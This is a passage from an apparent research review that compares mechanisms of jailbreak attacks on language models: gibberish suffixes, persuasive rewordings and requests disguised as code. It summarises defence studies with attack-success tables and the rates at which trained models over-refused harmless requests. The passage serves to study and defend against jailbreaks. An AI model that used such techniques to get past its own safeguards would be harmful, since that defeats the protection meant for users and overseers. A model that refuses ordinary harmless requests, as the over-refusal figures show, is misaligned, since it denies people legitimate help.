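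Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and tested them on seven models, making 35,000 attempts. They labelled each prompt with 37 human-readable features and used a learned causal graph to find which ones led to harmful replies. The main causes included how favourably the prompt described a character and how many steps the task had. Gibberish suffixes don't describe characters or add steps, so if these features really are causes, suffixes must work in another way. But the study didn't test gibberish suffixes, so it can't show whether both kinds of attack eventually affect the same processes inside the model.

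### What each view predicts for defences

If gibberish suffixes and persuasive prompts work through the same mechanism, training a model against one should also protect it against the other. Dékány and colleagues' results count against this. Training Llama 3 on altered embeddings protected it against GCG, which generates gibberish suffixes, but not against PAIR, which writes persuasive prompts. Training on persuasive rewordings did the reverse.

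If there are two separate failures, neither kind of training should help much against the other kind of attack. Chua and colleagues' results show that this prediction is too strong. They trained models on ordinary conversations and on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested them on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Their own method, HARC, uses the same data and also trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. The table gives attack success rates, except for the last column, which gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

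| Model | Training | PAIR | Persuasion | Disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | none | 47.0% | 65.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| | Refusals only | 4.7% | 3.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| | HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | none | 74.8% | 72.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| | Refusals only | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| | HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

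Ordinary refusal training greatly reduced the success of persuasion but also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Requests disguised as code remained hard to stop. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists, and these requests produce almost none. They didn't test attacks adapted to the trained models, so the low success rates for persuasion are probably optimistic.

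The third possibility is a continuum, with readable optimised prompts between the two extremes. If so, protection should weaken gradually as attacks become less like those in training. *GASP* (2024) reports such prompts, with optimised suffixes that read fluently. Jain and colleagues found that a small penalty on perplexity almost always got attacks past the simple filter, though less reliably past the one that checks short windows. But perplexity describes how the text looks, and two attacks that look alike may work differently inside the model.

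A defence that checks the model's reply blocks attacks with gibberish suffixes and attacks with more natural-looking ones at about the same rate. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested both kinds on 13 models, using Llama Guard to check the output. The filter blocked between 52% and 56% of the attacks, whichever method had produced the suffix.

I think the evidence fits two failures better than one. Suffixes, most role-play prompts and forced openings leave the harmful request explicit, and the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Persuasive rewordings and disguised code change the request itself, and the model often fails to detect the harm. This split doesn't match the one between readable and unreadable prompts. The weak result for templates on Qwen2 and the refusal signal that stayed active under PAIR don't fit this account well.

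Researchers could test this by optimising suffixes for the same requests at several levels of perplexity and measuring the harmfulness signal for each. If the signal stays high for fluent suffixes, readability matters less than whether the request is still visible. They could then train a model on the gibberish suffixes alone and test it on the fluent ones and on persuasive rewordings.

### Which image theories could apply

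Theories of non-robust features, superposition and excessive linearity could apply to gibberish suffixes, because a suffix doesn't change the right answer. If the model's answer changes anyway, that is an error, and something in the network must cause it.

A theory that only allows changes that keep the content the same can't explain persuasive prompts, because they work by changing the content. Image classifiers also have no instructions to follow or reasons to weigh. Wei and colleagues draw a similar distinction, noting that jailbreaks aim to bring out abilities the model has, while work on adversarial examples mostly aims to cause mistakes. A theory of persuasion would have to explain how much a model should believe what a user tells it, since a stated reason can change the right answer if it is true, and the model usually can't check.
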